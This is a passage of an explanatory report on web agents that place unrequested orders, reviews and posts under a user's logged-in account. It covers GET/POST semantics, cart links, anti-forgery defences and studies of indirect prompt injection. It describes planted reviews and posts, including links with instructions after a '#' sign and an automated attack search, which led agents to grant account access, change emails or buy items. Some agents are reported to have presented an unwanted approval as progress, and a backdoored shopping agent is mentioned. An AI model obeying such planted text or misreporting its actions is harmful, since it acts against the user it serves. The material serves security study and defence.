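# Unrequested purchases, reviews and posts by web agents

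## How a web agent acts on a user's account

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or opens URLs to carry out a task for a user. It often works while logged in to the user's accounts, so it acts in the user's name on sites such as shops and forums. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the customer reviews of a fax machine. The agent opens the product page, reads the reviews and writes a fair summary. It also places an order for the machine that the user didn't ask for, using the address and card the shop has on file. The order looks like any other order from that customer in the shop's records.

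In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a case close to the fax machine illustration. In both, the user asks for a summary and gets one, but also ends up with a lasting change to the account. Hossen asked agents to open a status page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The page contained a short planted note, worded like an ordinary workflow instruction, with a link to an access request that supposedly had to be cleared first. The agents followed the link, approved a third party's access to the user's account and reported the approval as progress. A companion test led agents to register a web address that would receive the account's billing events. With no defence in place, the unwanted change went through in all 73 runs with a planted note and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless one. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, both less capable than the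 strongest models of late 2026, and the outcome was an access grant or a registration, not an order.

Agents that can act on a user's accounts are now consumer products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working between chats, for its Pro subscribers. On 2 December it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). An agent signed in to a shop account with a saved card could order through the shop's checkout without going through ChatGPT Wallet. The checks on such an order depend on the agent and the shop.

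*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents Meta's agent, Muse, as the competitor to Dots. OpenAI also offers Dots to workplaces, including them in its ChatGPT Business plans and turning them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

### The agent's loop

A web agent consists of a language model and a program that runs a browser for it. The program captures the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model returns an action, and the program carries it out in the browser and sends back the resulting page. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program ends the run.

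*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent's actions as a loop. At step t, the agent A chooses the action a_t = A(h_t), where the history h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t} contains the user's task x and every observation o and action a up to that point. The agent therefore receives the user's request and the text of every page it has opened together, as a single input.

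Observations vary in form. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of simulated websites for testing agents. On these sites, the agent receives the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the current tab. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page that gives each element's role (link, button, text) and its wording. Each element can also carry a number. If the outline shows an "Add to Cart" button as element 1582, the model only has to return "click [1582]".

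The agent can only click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, open, close and switch tabs, go to an address, move back and forward, and stop with an answer. It has no "buy" or "post" action. In the fax machine case, the agent clicks the reviews tab, scrolls, clicks "Add to Cart", clicks through the checkout, clicks the button that places the order, and stops with its summary. It uses the same click command to open the reviews and to place the order, changing only the number that identifies the page element.

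*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a shop page where the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a stranger's review or open an advert. Other AI agents work through named tools, such as one that sends an email, and a developer can withhold that tool, but a web agent could do little without the click command.

### Servers, sessions and requests

Most of what an agent does in a browser changes nothing outside it. A shop's server stores the catalogue and each customer's cart, orders, saved addresses and reviews. A forum's server stores posts, comments, votes and subscriptions. Scrolling through reviews does not change these records, because the page on the screen is a copy. The records change when the browser sends a state-changing request, which is a message that alters what the server stores.

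*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes policing agents' requests rather than their clicks. A click at a given spot on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on what is there. The request that follows is much easier to interpret. In the paper's example, a POST request to a particular address on GitLab, a site for sharing code, adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or menu led to it.

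The server also has to attribute each request to someone. When a user logs in, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The logged-in state that results is a session. Anything that arrives with a valid session cookie counts as coming from the account holder, and the cookie carries no information about whether a person or a program pressed the button. (An older attack, cross-site request forgery, exploits the same attribution without any AI.)

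Which of a user's accounts an agent can act on depends partly on the browser it uses. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that run as extensions in the user's everyday browser, agents that start a fresh browser on the user's machine, and agents that run in a remote, isolated browser. An extension can use every account the user is already signed in to. A fresh browser starts with no accounts signed in, though the agent can log in during the task. Remote agents also start without the user's accounts, but some let the user log in and keep that login for later tasks.

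The two most common kinds of web request are GET and POST. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a page when someone follows an ordinary link or enters an address. It sends a POST request to submit data, such as a completed checkout form or the text of a review. The web's technical standard classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender is not asking the server to change anything. On a site that follows this convention, an agent that only opens addresses can't alter a cart or an order history. But the site's developers decide what their server does with each request, and they can let a GET request add an item to a cart.

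### What counts as an unrequested action

An unrequested action is a change an agent makes on a website's server that the user's task neither asked for nor required. Viewing irrelevant pages wastes time but is not an unrequested action, because it changes no record. Users don't state every step, so the definition also excludes steps the task requires, such as adding an item to the cart when the user asks for an order.

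An action can be unrequested even when the user asked for that type of action, because the details also matter. In one of Hossen's control tests, the task authorised access to one account, but the page showed a request for access to another. The page contained no hostile text. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the request on the page in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 approved it in none. By the same reasoning, ordering the wrong fax machine is an unrequested purchase even when the user wanted a fax machine.

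An action can also be partly requested. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes an agent that correctly proceeds to checkout, but with an unrequested warranty that the shop has added to the cart. The paper calls the result an unauthorised consequence, an outcome that the task does not support.

Whether the user authorised an action is harder to judge when the task is vague. In Hossen's companion test, the user told the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the page supplied the address that would receive the billing data. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose where the data should go. That seems right for billing data, but the same standard would be too strict for an agent told to buy whichever kettle reviewers like best, since the user has asked it to choose. Villa and Tan accordingly exclude from the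 scope of their defence fake reviews that only influence which product the agent chooses, and treat them as a moderation problem that shops had long before agents.

Leaking a user's data is a different harm from taking unrequested actions. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on confidentiality, which send private data to the wrong party, from attacks on integrity, which cause consequential actions under the user's account. Meng and colleagues describe a confidentiality attack on Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. The user asked it to investigate an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, and text in the issue directed it to copy the user's private email address from another site and pass it to the attacker. The attack didn't change the user's accounts. An agent that replies to a review with the user's card number causes both harms, because the reply is both an unrequested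 post and a leak.

The definition also excludes harm that the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to publish fifty fake reviews, all fifty are requested actions, and the question is whether the agent should have refused. Clumsy steps that the task required are excluded too. If a shop shows the delivery charge only in the cart, an agent asked for the total price has to put the item there to find out. Whether it may leave the item there afterwards is less clear, since the user pays for a forgotten item only if they later check out without noticing it.

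### Where such actions come from

Researchers have studied planted content more than any other cause. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in content that an agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text goes into the user's own instruction.) Indirect injection works because the model receives the user's task and the page's text together, in the single input described above, and according to Wang and colleagues it cannot reliably treat the task as instruction and the page's text as data.

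An attacker can reach an agent without breaking into anything. Zverev and colleagues list three positions from which to do so: running a whole website, posting on a trusted site as an ordinary user, or controlling a frame on a trusted page, such as an advert. They note that a crafted review posted by an ordinary user can trigger a purchase. Shapira and colleagues found that planting text disguised as help with the user's task was effective. This suits open-ended requests like "summarise this page" particularly well, because the agent is already working out its own steps.

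Misleading page design can produce the same purchase without any text aimed at an AI. The warranty in the cart is one example. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) gives another, a simulated shop with a cart add-on that defaults to a donation of 20% of the item's price. The shop's owner is responsible in these cases, and the same design could also mislead a human shopper.

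A rarer possibility is that someone has tampered with the model. *BadAgent* (2024) demonstrates a shopping agent trained on poisoned data to click a special button whenever one appears. In the experiment, the button was only a stand-in for an attack. Such an agent can misbehave even when its instructions are ordinary, because the fault comes from its training data.

An agent can also act wrongly by mistake, when it misreads the task or picks the button next to the right one. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) excludes such mistakes from what its defence guarantees. This exclusion is reasonable because hiding hostile text doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood its user. An order may look the same in the shop's database whatever caused it. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs the agent's log of what it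 read and did and, for tampering, some knowledge of how the model was trained.

### The simulated shop and forum

Few researchers would run these experiments on live shops with real cards, so much of the work uses two sites from WebArena, a shop and a forum. Zhou and colleagues built the shop, OneStopMarket, on Magento, a widely used software for online shops, and filled it with about 90,000 products and their reviews from real retail sites. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and has 95 sections and 127,390 posts. Agents start logged in through a stored cookie. On the shop they act for a customer with more than 35 past orders, and on the forum for an active member with many posts and comments. Researchers can reset both sites after a run.

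WebArena came with 812 tasks across these and other sites. *CoAct* (2024) lists summarising a product's reviews among the standard task types on the shop. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) kept the shop and the forum, added a site for classified adverts, and introduced 910 new tasks that an agent can solve only by looking at pictures. This makes the sites useful for studying planted images as well as planted text. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on the shop, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) adapts it for security tests in which the agent also has tools for managing passwords and credit cards.

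OneStopMarket has a working checkout but no connection to a bank and no real customer to query a charge, so a high rate of unwanted orders there shows how often agents submit them, not how many a real shop would ship. The original scoring can also miss unwanted orders. For tasks that should change something, Zhou and colleagues inspect the site, including its database, to check, for example, whether an order exists. For tasks that only seek information, they compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, so an agent that correctly summarised the fax machine's reviews and then bought the machine would have received full marks.

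## Web requests that change a cart, an order or a forum account

An agent can add an item to a cart by clicking one button or opening one URL. Placing an order usually takes several steps and a payment method, and posting on a forum requires logging in and submitting a form. How easily an agent can do any of these unasked depends largely on whether the server accepts a GET request for the change or requires a POST, and on what the request must contain besides the session cookie.

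Many sites put an unpredictable value, called an anti-forgery token, in their forms and require it back to show that a request came from their own page. For sensitive changes, some also require a fresh login, in which the user enters a password or code again even though the session is still valid.

### Ten common requests

Ten kinds of request cover most of what an agent could do unasked on a shop or forum site. The steps in the table begin at the page or link where the agent starts and end with the change on the server, with the user already logged in where the site requires it.

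| Request | Usual method | Steps | Token or fresh login | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | POST from a button, GET from an add-to-cart link | 1 | Token on many forms, none on a link | Remove the item |
| Prefilled cart link | GET | 1 | Neither | Remove the items, and rebuild the old cart if the link replaced it |
| Express checkout | GET to open, POST to pay | 2 or more | Sign-in to the payment service, sometimes with a code | Leave before paying; afterwards, cancel or return |
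| One-click order | POST | 1 or 2 | Token usual, fresh login varies | Cancel in time or return the goods |
| Cancellation of an order | POST | 2 or 3 | Token usual, fresh login rare | Order again, if price and stock allow |
| Review and rating | POST | 2 or 3 | Token usual, fresh login rare | Edit or delete, where the shop allows it |
| Forum post | POST | 2 or 3 | Token usual, fresh login rare | Delete, though others may have read or copied it |
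| Comment | POST | 2 | Token usual, fresh login rare | Delete, with the same drawback |
| Vote | POST | 1 | Token usual, fresh login rare | Withdraw the vote |
| Logout | GET or POST | 1 | Often neither | Log in again |

Shopify and WooCommerce, two widely used shop platforms, document how their cart links and checkouts work. The entries for one-click orders, cancellations, reviews and forum activity reflect common practice, but individual sites differ. For example, a shop may hold a review until a moderator approves it, or let customers cancel only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

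Most changes with lasting effects go through POST, usually with a token. Carts are the main exception. WooCommerce's *Orders*, an index of its documentation, describes custom links that add products to a cart, set the quantity and send the customer to another page. A shop risks little by accepting a GET request for this, since the customer hasn't paid and can remove the item. Many sites also accept GET requests for logging out, because the user only has to log in again.

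Magento and Postmill, the software behind WebArena's shop and forum, put tokens in their forms. When an agent clicks a button to submit a form, the browser sends every field, including the hidden one with the token, so the agent doesn't have to handle the token itself.

Nearly every change in the table has some remedy, but the user has to notice the change first. The harm is easy to overlook when an agent cancels a wanted order. The cancellation costs the user nothing at first, but the item may be more expensive or out of stock by the time the user notices.

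### The rule on safe methods

HTTP, the technical standard that classes GET as safe, defines a safe method as one whose meaning is "essentially read-only", in wording that thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes. POST potentially isn't safe, as a comparison table in IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) sets out. (The IETF is the body that publishes the standard.)

The definition concerns only what the sender asks for, so a server may still log a visit or count a page view. An address can also name an unsafe action, for example by ending in `do=delete`. Since 2014, the standard has required site owners to block such actions when the request uses a safe method. The earlier version only advised that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve.

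A case from 2005 shows what can happen when sites don't follow that advice. That May, Google launched a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Within days, users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing. Backpack's makers explained in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the accelerator was requesting the addresses behind links such as "delete this". It ran in the user's own browser, so it could reach pages behind a login. Confirmation boxes didn't help, because the accelerator requested the address without triggering the "Are you sure?" prompt attached to the link.

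One commenter on the post reported that the program had deleted sales leads from a company database. Another could no longer use webmail because the accelerator kept opening the sign-out link. Others tested it on their own pages and lost nothing, so it evidently didn't follow every link. A trade press article, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005), reported broken web applications and users who received pages under other people's logins.

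Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Some commenters held that any site that deletes data in response to GET is broken. David Heinemeier Hansson replied that developers had relied on logins to keep automated programs away from such links, and that the standard discouraged such use of GET without forbidding it. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, also noted that the standards define "SHOULD NOT" as weaker than a ban. In October, Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, relayed a statement from Google to WordPress developers that in practice the accelerator skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark.

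Web agents recreate the conditions of 2005 because they follow links while logged in as the user and can open an address directly, without the click that would bring up a confirmation box. Google's remedy of skipping encrypted pages wouldn't work for agents. Nearly all shops and forums now encrypt their pages, so an agent that skipped them could do almost nothing.

The version of the standard in force in 2005 also explained the rule, saying that a server might still produce side effects in response to a GET request, but that "the user did not request the side-effects" and so wasn't accountable for them. The same reasoning would excuse a user whose agent opened a link that turned out to change something. It's harder to apply to a POST request, which a site can reasonably treat as a request for a change.

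### From a cart link to a stored cart

Cart links change what a server stores in response to GET, and shops offer them on purpose. WooCommerce's *Shareable Checkout URLs* documents links of this form:

`shop.example/checkout-link/?products=123:2,456:1&coupon=SPRING10`

When an agent opens the link, the browser sends a GET request to the shop. The server reads the part after the question mark, which lists two units of product 123, one unit of product 456 and a discount code. It puts the products in a cart, applies the code and redirects the browser to the checkout page. The address of that page contains the ID of the session that stores the cart. Shops keep sessions even for visitors who haven't logged in. The server saves later changes at the checkout in the same session, so the customer can come back to the cart or share it. The agent takes only one action, and the first page it sees is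 a checkout with the products already there.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for agents that shop on a buyer's behalf, has its own version of the cart link. Under UCP's *Permalink Capability* (2026), opening `shop.example/buy/sku_123:2` requests two units of one item. The shop redirects the browser to a suitable page and may merge the items into the buyer's existing cart, start a new cart or start a separate checkout.

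If the shop merges the cart from an unrequested link with the user's own, the user may pay for the extra item with their next real order. If the link opens a separate checkout, it probably has no effect unless the agent goes on to pay.

A cart link can also fill in other parts of the order. UCP allows links to supply an email address, discount codes, a pickup point and a preferred payment service. Shopify's *Create cart permalinks* describes an older format with fields for the recipient's name and full delivery address. A malicious link could therefore open a checkout with a stranger's address already entered. If the agent then paid without checking the address, the shop would send the goods to the stranger. But a UCP link can't set the price, because shops must not take totals, order status or other server-controlled values from the link. Links also must not contain payment credentials or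 session cookies.

Shopify now recommends its newer links, which follow UCP, over the older format. Both lead to the checkout by default but can lead to the cart instead, and neither supports subscriptions. In a thread on Shopify's community forum, *Pre-load cart with subscription/plan products using permalinks*, a developer from the subscription app Subify posted a different kind of address, which empties the cart and then adds a product on a subscription plan. An agent that opened such an address would remove everything already in the user's cart, and the user would be billed repeatedly if they bought the new item.

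Shops value these links because they work for anyone who opens them. Shopify's *Cart permalinks* suggests putting them in web pages, email campaigns, social media posts and chat messages. Each link can be reused, and it creates a new checkout for each customer. Other companies' platforms also depend on them. On WooCommerce's feature request board, the user namzjenn explained that Meta now sends buyers from its own platforms to the shop's site through a long URL that fills the cart. WooCommerce has supported these URLs since version 10.

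Links in an email campaign can't rely on an anti-forgery token, because the shop creates the token when it serves a page to a particular visitor, and the links have to work for people who have never visited the shop. BigCommerce's *Create Cart Redirect URL* describes a more restrictive design, in which the developer creates a cart through a programming interface and then obtains a link to it. The link works once and expires after 30 days. Nobody can make one just by writing product numbers into an address, but a single-use link doesn't suit a mass mailing.

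UCP's rules account for the problem that Web Accelerator exposed. According to its security notes, browsers, link-preview bots and security scanners open cart links without any buyer's intent. Shops may therefore fill the cart when a link is opened, but they must not treat this as permission to place an order, charge the buyer or complete the checkout.

### Payment and saved details

After the redirect, the agent is at a checkout with items in the cart, but it hasn't placed an order. A new customer still has to enter contact details, an address and a card number, choose a delivery method and press the button that places the order. An agent without a card number normally can't get past the payment form, whatever text it has read.

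Saved details remove most of that barrier. If the shop already has the user's address and card on file, the agent may need only one more click, which is a routine action for it. Express checkout shortens the process further by taking the buyer straight to a payment service. Shopify's older cart links accept a setting that opens Shop Pay, its service for paying with stored details, and newer ones can set Shop Pay as the preferred method. Opening the link still doesn't charge the user.

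The buyer may have to complete a further check on the checkout page at this stage. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* mentions a Shop Pay login, a payment challenge and a review step. Whether any of them appears depends on the shop and the payment.

Shopify's interfaces for AI agents also treat carts and orders differently. An agent can create, change and delete carts without logging in, but the checkout tools require authentication or a signed request. For an agent running in the buyer's browser, Shopify's checkout page offers a tool that places the order after the buyer confirms it. The page has no tool for cancelling the checkout, though the agent can return to the storefront before it orders.

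These arrangements cover agents that use the tools. An agent that works by clicking, like the one in the fax machine example, uses the same checkout page and button as a person. Whether the buyer gets a chance to confirm then depends on the agent's settings and behaviour, unless the page or the payment service requires something only the buyer can provide.

Magento's Instant Purchase lets logged-in customers with a saved card and default addresses order directly from the product page. This skips the cart and checkout pages, where an unwanted order could otherwise be stopped. An agent that mistakes the purchase button for another control could therefore place an order with one click, or two if the shop asks for confirmation.

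### POST requests that also work as GET

Cart links use GET requests by design. Other parts of a site may also accept GET requests, even if the developers did not intend it. For example, a form may send its data by POST, but the server may respond in the same way to a GET request with the data in the address. Anyone could then create a link that has the same effect as submitting the form.

This happens because many sites are built on frameworks, ready-made code that receives requests and passes their contents to the developer's program. *When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) examines how popular frameworks do this. Plain PHP, a common language for websites, can merge values from the address and the form into one list, and a script responds to either method unless the developer checks which one arrived. Laravel, Flask and Rails behave similarly only if the developer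 explicitly opens an address to both methods. Django and Express separate the two sources of values more clearly.

The researchers also measured how often real sites behave this way, in what they believe is the first large-scale study of the question. Their program visited up to 10 pages on each of the 10,000 most popular sites in a public ranking, filled in forms with harmless values and clicked selected buttons. It recorded the POST requests that the browser sent. Where possible, it then resent each one to the same place on the server as a GET request, with the submitted values moved into the address.

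Some servers ignore the submitted values and return the same page to everyone, so a matching response alone would prove little. The program therefore also sent a GET request with no values to the same address as a baseline. If a search form submitted the word "kettle" by POST, for example, the program would request the search page once with "kettle" in the address and once with no values. The case counted only if the response to the converted request matched the original response and the response to the empty request didn't.

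Two responses matched if they had the same status code and a structural similarity of at least 0.95. For ordinary web pages, the program compared the sequence of HTML tags and ignored the text, so a success message and an error message in the same layout could match. To check for such mistakes, a reviewer inspected 30 requests that the program had classed as interchangeable and judged that all 30 produced equivalent responses. The reviewer also inspected 30 that the program had rejected and found no missed equivalents.

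The program found at least one interchangeable request on 407 of the 10,000 sites, or 4.1%. It captured POST requests on only 3,200 sites and could convert and replay at least one on 2,734, so the 407 sites make up 14.9% of those with replayed requests. Of 14,244 individual requests, 1,228 (8.6%) were interchangeable. Another 1,782 converted requests also matched the original response, but the researchers left them out of the main result because the empty baseline request matched it too.

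Golinelli and colleagues also tested whether anti-forgery tokens still worked after the conversion. They took the 115 interchangeable requests that contained something resembling a token and resent both versions with the token missing or altered. In 7 cases, on two sites, the server rejected the POST request but accepted the equivalent GET request.

For a much larger group, 78 of the 115 requests, sites accepted invalid tokens whether the request was sent as GET or POST. Those requests may have had no working token check, or the field may have served another purpose, since the researchers identified tokens by names such as "nonce" and "state". Only one request was clearly rejected for an invalid token when sent as GET. The rest gave mixed or inconclusive results, or failed even when the researchers resent the original POST.

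The results are limited evidence about carts, orders and forum accounts because the program never logged in, so it couldn't test most of the functions in which an agent could act under a user's name. It also avoided actions that looked destructive or likely to change data. Searches and visitor tracking were the most common interchangeable requests. About a third had labels suggesting more sensitive functions, including logins, carts and content creation, but an automatic classifier assigned those labels, partly from words in the address. An equivalent response also doesn't prove that the server changed anything. The study shows that servers often fail to separate the two methods, but the share of shops and forums that would accept an order or a comment by GET remains unknown.

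### Forged requests and the usual defences

Sites began using tokens because of cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a state-changing request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attack has existed since the 1990s and got its name in 2001, according to *CORSICA* (Dresen, Kappert and colleagues, 2020). The paper also describes a 2007 attack on Gmail, in which a malicious page made a logged-in user's browser send Gmail a request to create a mail filter. The browser attached the user's session cookie, as it did to every request to Gmail, and Gmail created the filter, which forwarded the user's email to the attacker.

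The malicious page never sees the cookie. Browsers prevent one site from reading another site's responses but let it send requests to that site, because links, embedded images and forms depend on such requests. The attacker only needs the request to make a change on the server and doesn't need to read the response.

In *Deemon*, Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues (2017) give three conditions for such an attack. The request must cause a change that matters for security. The attacker must be able to construct it reliably, which means knowing every value it has to contain. And the server must process it as part of the user's logged-in session. Their automated tests of ten popular open-source web applications found 14 previously unknown weaknesses of this kind in four of them.

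An anti-forgery token prevents other sites from constructing a valid request in advance. When the forum sends a user the page with the comment form, it puts a random value in a hidden field and links that value to the user's session. The browser sends the value back with the comment. A page on another site can copy the rest of the form but can't read the value, so the forum rejects the forged request.

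A site can also use the SameSite setting on its login cookie to limit when the browser sends the cookie with requests that start on other sites. Under the common setting, Lax, the browser withholds the cookie from a POST request that another site starts. It sends the cookie when the user follows a link from another site, because that is a GET request to open a page. Someone who clicks a forum link in a search engine therefore arrives logged in. A stricter setting withholds the cookie even then, so the user appears logged out after following a link from another site.

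Both defences rely on the rule that safe methods, such as GET, shouldn't change anything. Lax therefore lets GET requests through, and frameworks typically check tokens only on methods such as POST. If a server accepts a change by GET, both defences may fail to apply, which is why the seven token failures matter despite their small number.

### Four routes to the same comment

Suppose a user has an agent browsing in a logged-in session, and someone wants a comment to appear on a forum under that user's name. The comment could reach the forum by four routes, which differ in who builds the request and where it starts.

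In a forged cross-site POST, the agent visits a page that the attacker controls, and code on the page submits a hidden form to the forum. The agent doesn't have to read or obey anything on the page, so this is ordinary cross-site request forgery (CSRF) with an agent using the browser instead of a person. If the forum's login cookie is set to SameSite=Lax, the browser doesn't send it with the POST, and the forum receives a comment from an anonymous visitor. Even if the browser did send the cookie, the request would lack the CSRF token.

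An attacker can put the text of a comment in the address of a link to the forum. If the agent clicks that link on another site, the browser sends the forum's cookie with the GET request, even if the cookie is set to SameSite=Lax. The forum probably won't check a GET request for a CSRF token. The attack fails if the forum accepts comments only by POST, but it may succeed if the forum also accepts them by GET.

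An agent can also open the address directly. For example, it might find the address in a review and enter it with its "go to an address" command. The browser then treats the request as if a user had typed the address. No other site started the request, so even the stricter SameSite setting doesn't withhold the cookie. The comment still appears only if the forum accepts comments by GET, and such a forum could block it by checking a token on the request.

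Finally, the agent can go to the forum, type the comment into the form and click the post button. The browser then sends a POST request from the forum's own page, with the session cookie and a valid token.

| Route | Login cookie under Lax | Token | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged cross-site POST | Withheld | Missing | The SameSite setting or the token check |
| Cross-site GET link | Sent | Missing, but sites seldom check it on GET | Refusing changes by GET, a token check on GET or the stricter SameSite setting |
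| Address the agent opens directly | Sent | Missing, but sites seldom check it on GET | Refusing changes by GET or a token check on GET |
| Button on the site's own page | Sent | Present and valid | None of these defences |

A cart link is meant to work when a customer clicks it on another site or opens it directly. A shop that offers such links can't refuse them without losing the feature, so it has to rely on the steps that come after the cart.

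An agent that clicks the button gets past every defence in the table because those defences test where a request came from. A valid token shows that the browser loaded the site's form, and the cookie shows that someone logged in on that browser. Both are true when an agent posts an unrequested comment. In ordinary CSRF, the attacker has to guess a token that only the user's browser holds. An attacker who can influence an agent doesn't have to guess the token or construct a request, because the agent opens the real form and the browser fills in the token. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) compares a language model in a similar position to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that misuses its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

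Canopy Management, an agency that advises online sellers, notes that a cart change made through Shopify's in-page tools behaves like the shopper's own and opens the same cart panel. Some shops can tell that an agent is present, because Shopify's in-browser checkout tools require the agent's browser to authenticate its requests. Even then, the shop doesn't know whether the user wanted the order. It would have to ask the user, for instance through a confirmation or a fresh login that the agent can't complete alone.

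## How planted text and images steer the agent

An attacker can place an order or post a comment from someone else's account by getting that person's agent to send the request. The attacker uses an ordinary account to post a review, product listing, picture or forum post. The agent reads it while working on the user's task, and this changes the agent's next action. The site then carries out the agent's request, which arrives with a valid session cookie and, if the agent submitted a form, a valid token.

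In the fax machine example, the attacker only has to post a review of the machine. The shop shows the review to every visitor, and an agent that has to summarise the reviews can't skip it. The attacker controls part of one observation, o_t, but not the user's task x or the agent A. If the program keeps earlier observations in the history h_t, a review that the agent reads at step 3 can still affect what it clicks at step 8.

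Researchers have tested three ways for an attacker to change what the agent does. The first is to plant an instruction that the model treats as part of its task. The second is to alter a picture so that the model picks the wrong item or outputs a command the attacker chose. The third is to forge an entry in the list of page elements, so that the model clicks the wrong button while trying to do what the user asked. Planting an instruction requires little more than an account on the site. Altering a picture usually requires a copy of a model that the agent uses, and forging an entry requires knowledge of how the agent's program describes pages.

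### Instructions in text

A planted instruction works better if it looks like a step in the user's own task. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WASP* with planted posts on WebArena's forum and its copy of GitLab. The attacker could write issues, posts and comments like any other member, but couldn't change the page layout, create pop-ups or see inside the agent. The user asked for something small, such as an upvote on a post. The attacker claimed that the agent first had to open another page and do something there, such as changing the account's email address.

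One version of the planted text named the user's task, which the attacker knew, as the reason for the detour. The other referred only to "your task". Naming the task raised the share of tests in which the text diverted the agent, from 7.1% to 22.6% for GPT-4o and from 32.1% to 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both agents had a warning about planted instructions in their system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A real attacker can't see what the user typed, but can often guess the task from the page. An agent that opens the reviews of a fax machine is probably summarising them or deciding whether to buy.

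The instruction also has to remain available to the model when the agent moves to another page. Some agent programs give the model only the current page and its address, so the model loses the text of a review as soon as it leaves the page. Evtimov and colleagues avoided this by putting the instruction in the link itself, after a # sign. The server ignores that part of an address, but the agent still receives it along with the next page. Against OpenAI's o1 model, these links diverted the agent in 97.6% of tests, compared with 73.8% for plain text. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that plain text may be easier for a model to disregard because it reveals the attacker's goal at once.

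Newer models are much better at ignoring familiar kinds of planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 planted instructions from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates services such as email, banking and Slack. The attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases against a GPT-5.2 agent with no added defences.

Yet in every run without a defense, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted on Hossen's planted notes, which fitted the user's task. The two experiments used different kinds of agent, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, a low success rate for published attacks is weak evidence that an agent will ignore a note written to fit its task.

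### Automated search and commercial browsers

*WASP* uses pages, text positions and wording chosen by hand. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, automates these choices. It first runs the target agent on an ordinary task in a sandbox and records which pages the agent opens and which parts of them it uses. It ranks the places where an outsider could write something, puts a placeholder in the most promising one, and runs the agent again to record how it reasons about the placeholder. A language model then writes an instruction to suit that reasoning.

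Next, MUZZLE runs the whole task with the instruction in place, and another model judges whether the attack worked. If it failed, MUZZLE rewrites the text or tries a different place. MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications, in tests that covered ten attacker goals, three language models and two agent programs. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, and one was a phishing scheme designed for agents.

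The attacker in this study needs no access to the model's internals. While searching for attacks, the attacker runs a copy of the agent and watches the traffic between it and the model. Carrying out an attack requires only an ordinary user's account, though the attacker may also run a website. The count of 44 working attacks doesn't show how often an agent would fall for one, but it does show that an attacker can test attacks on a copy of the agent until one works. Fixed collections of attacks like AgentDojo's don't capture this.

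Such attacks also work on products people use. In August 2026, at the Black Hat USA security conference, the company Zenity presented a class of attacks on AI browsers that it calls PleaseFix. In one technique, Intent Collision, the attacker hides instructions in ordinary content so that the agent acts for the attacker. Zenity notes in its account of the talk that the browser's separation between sites no longer protects the user once an agent can read content from one source and act on another while logged in.

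Zenity names Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas among the browsers in its demonstrations. Notebookcheck also lists Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, and says Zenity first showed the flaw on Comet in March. The planted content could be an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

The reported effects go beyond unwanted items in a cart to stolen data, hijacked accounts and even control of the user's device, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, a security vendor's summary, adds that approval prompts didn't reliably stop every attack and that the research didn't confirm widespread exploitation. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work on commercial agents, but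 not how often they would cause an agent on a shop or forum to order or post something.

### Altered images

An attacker can also alter a picture in ways that people don't notice but that change a model's response. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen output, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. The calculation requires a copy of the model, or of one similar enough that the same changes work on both.

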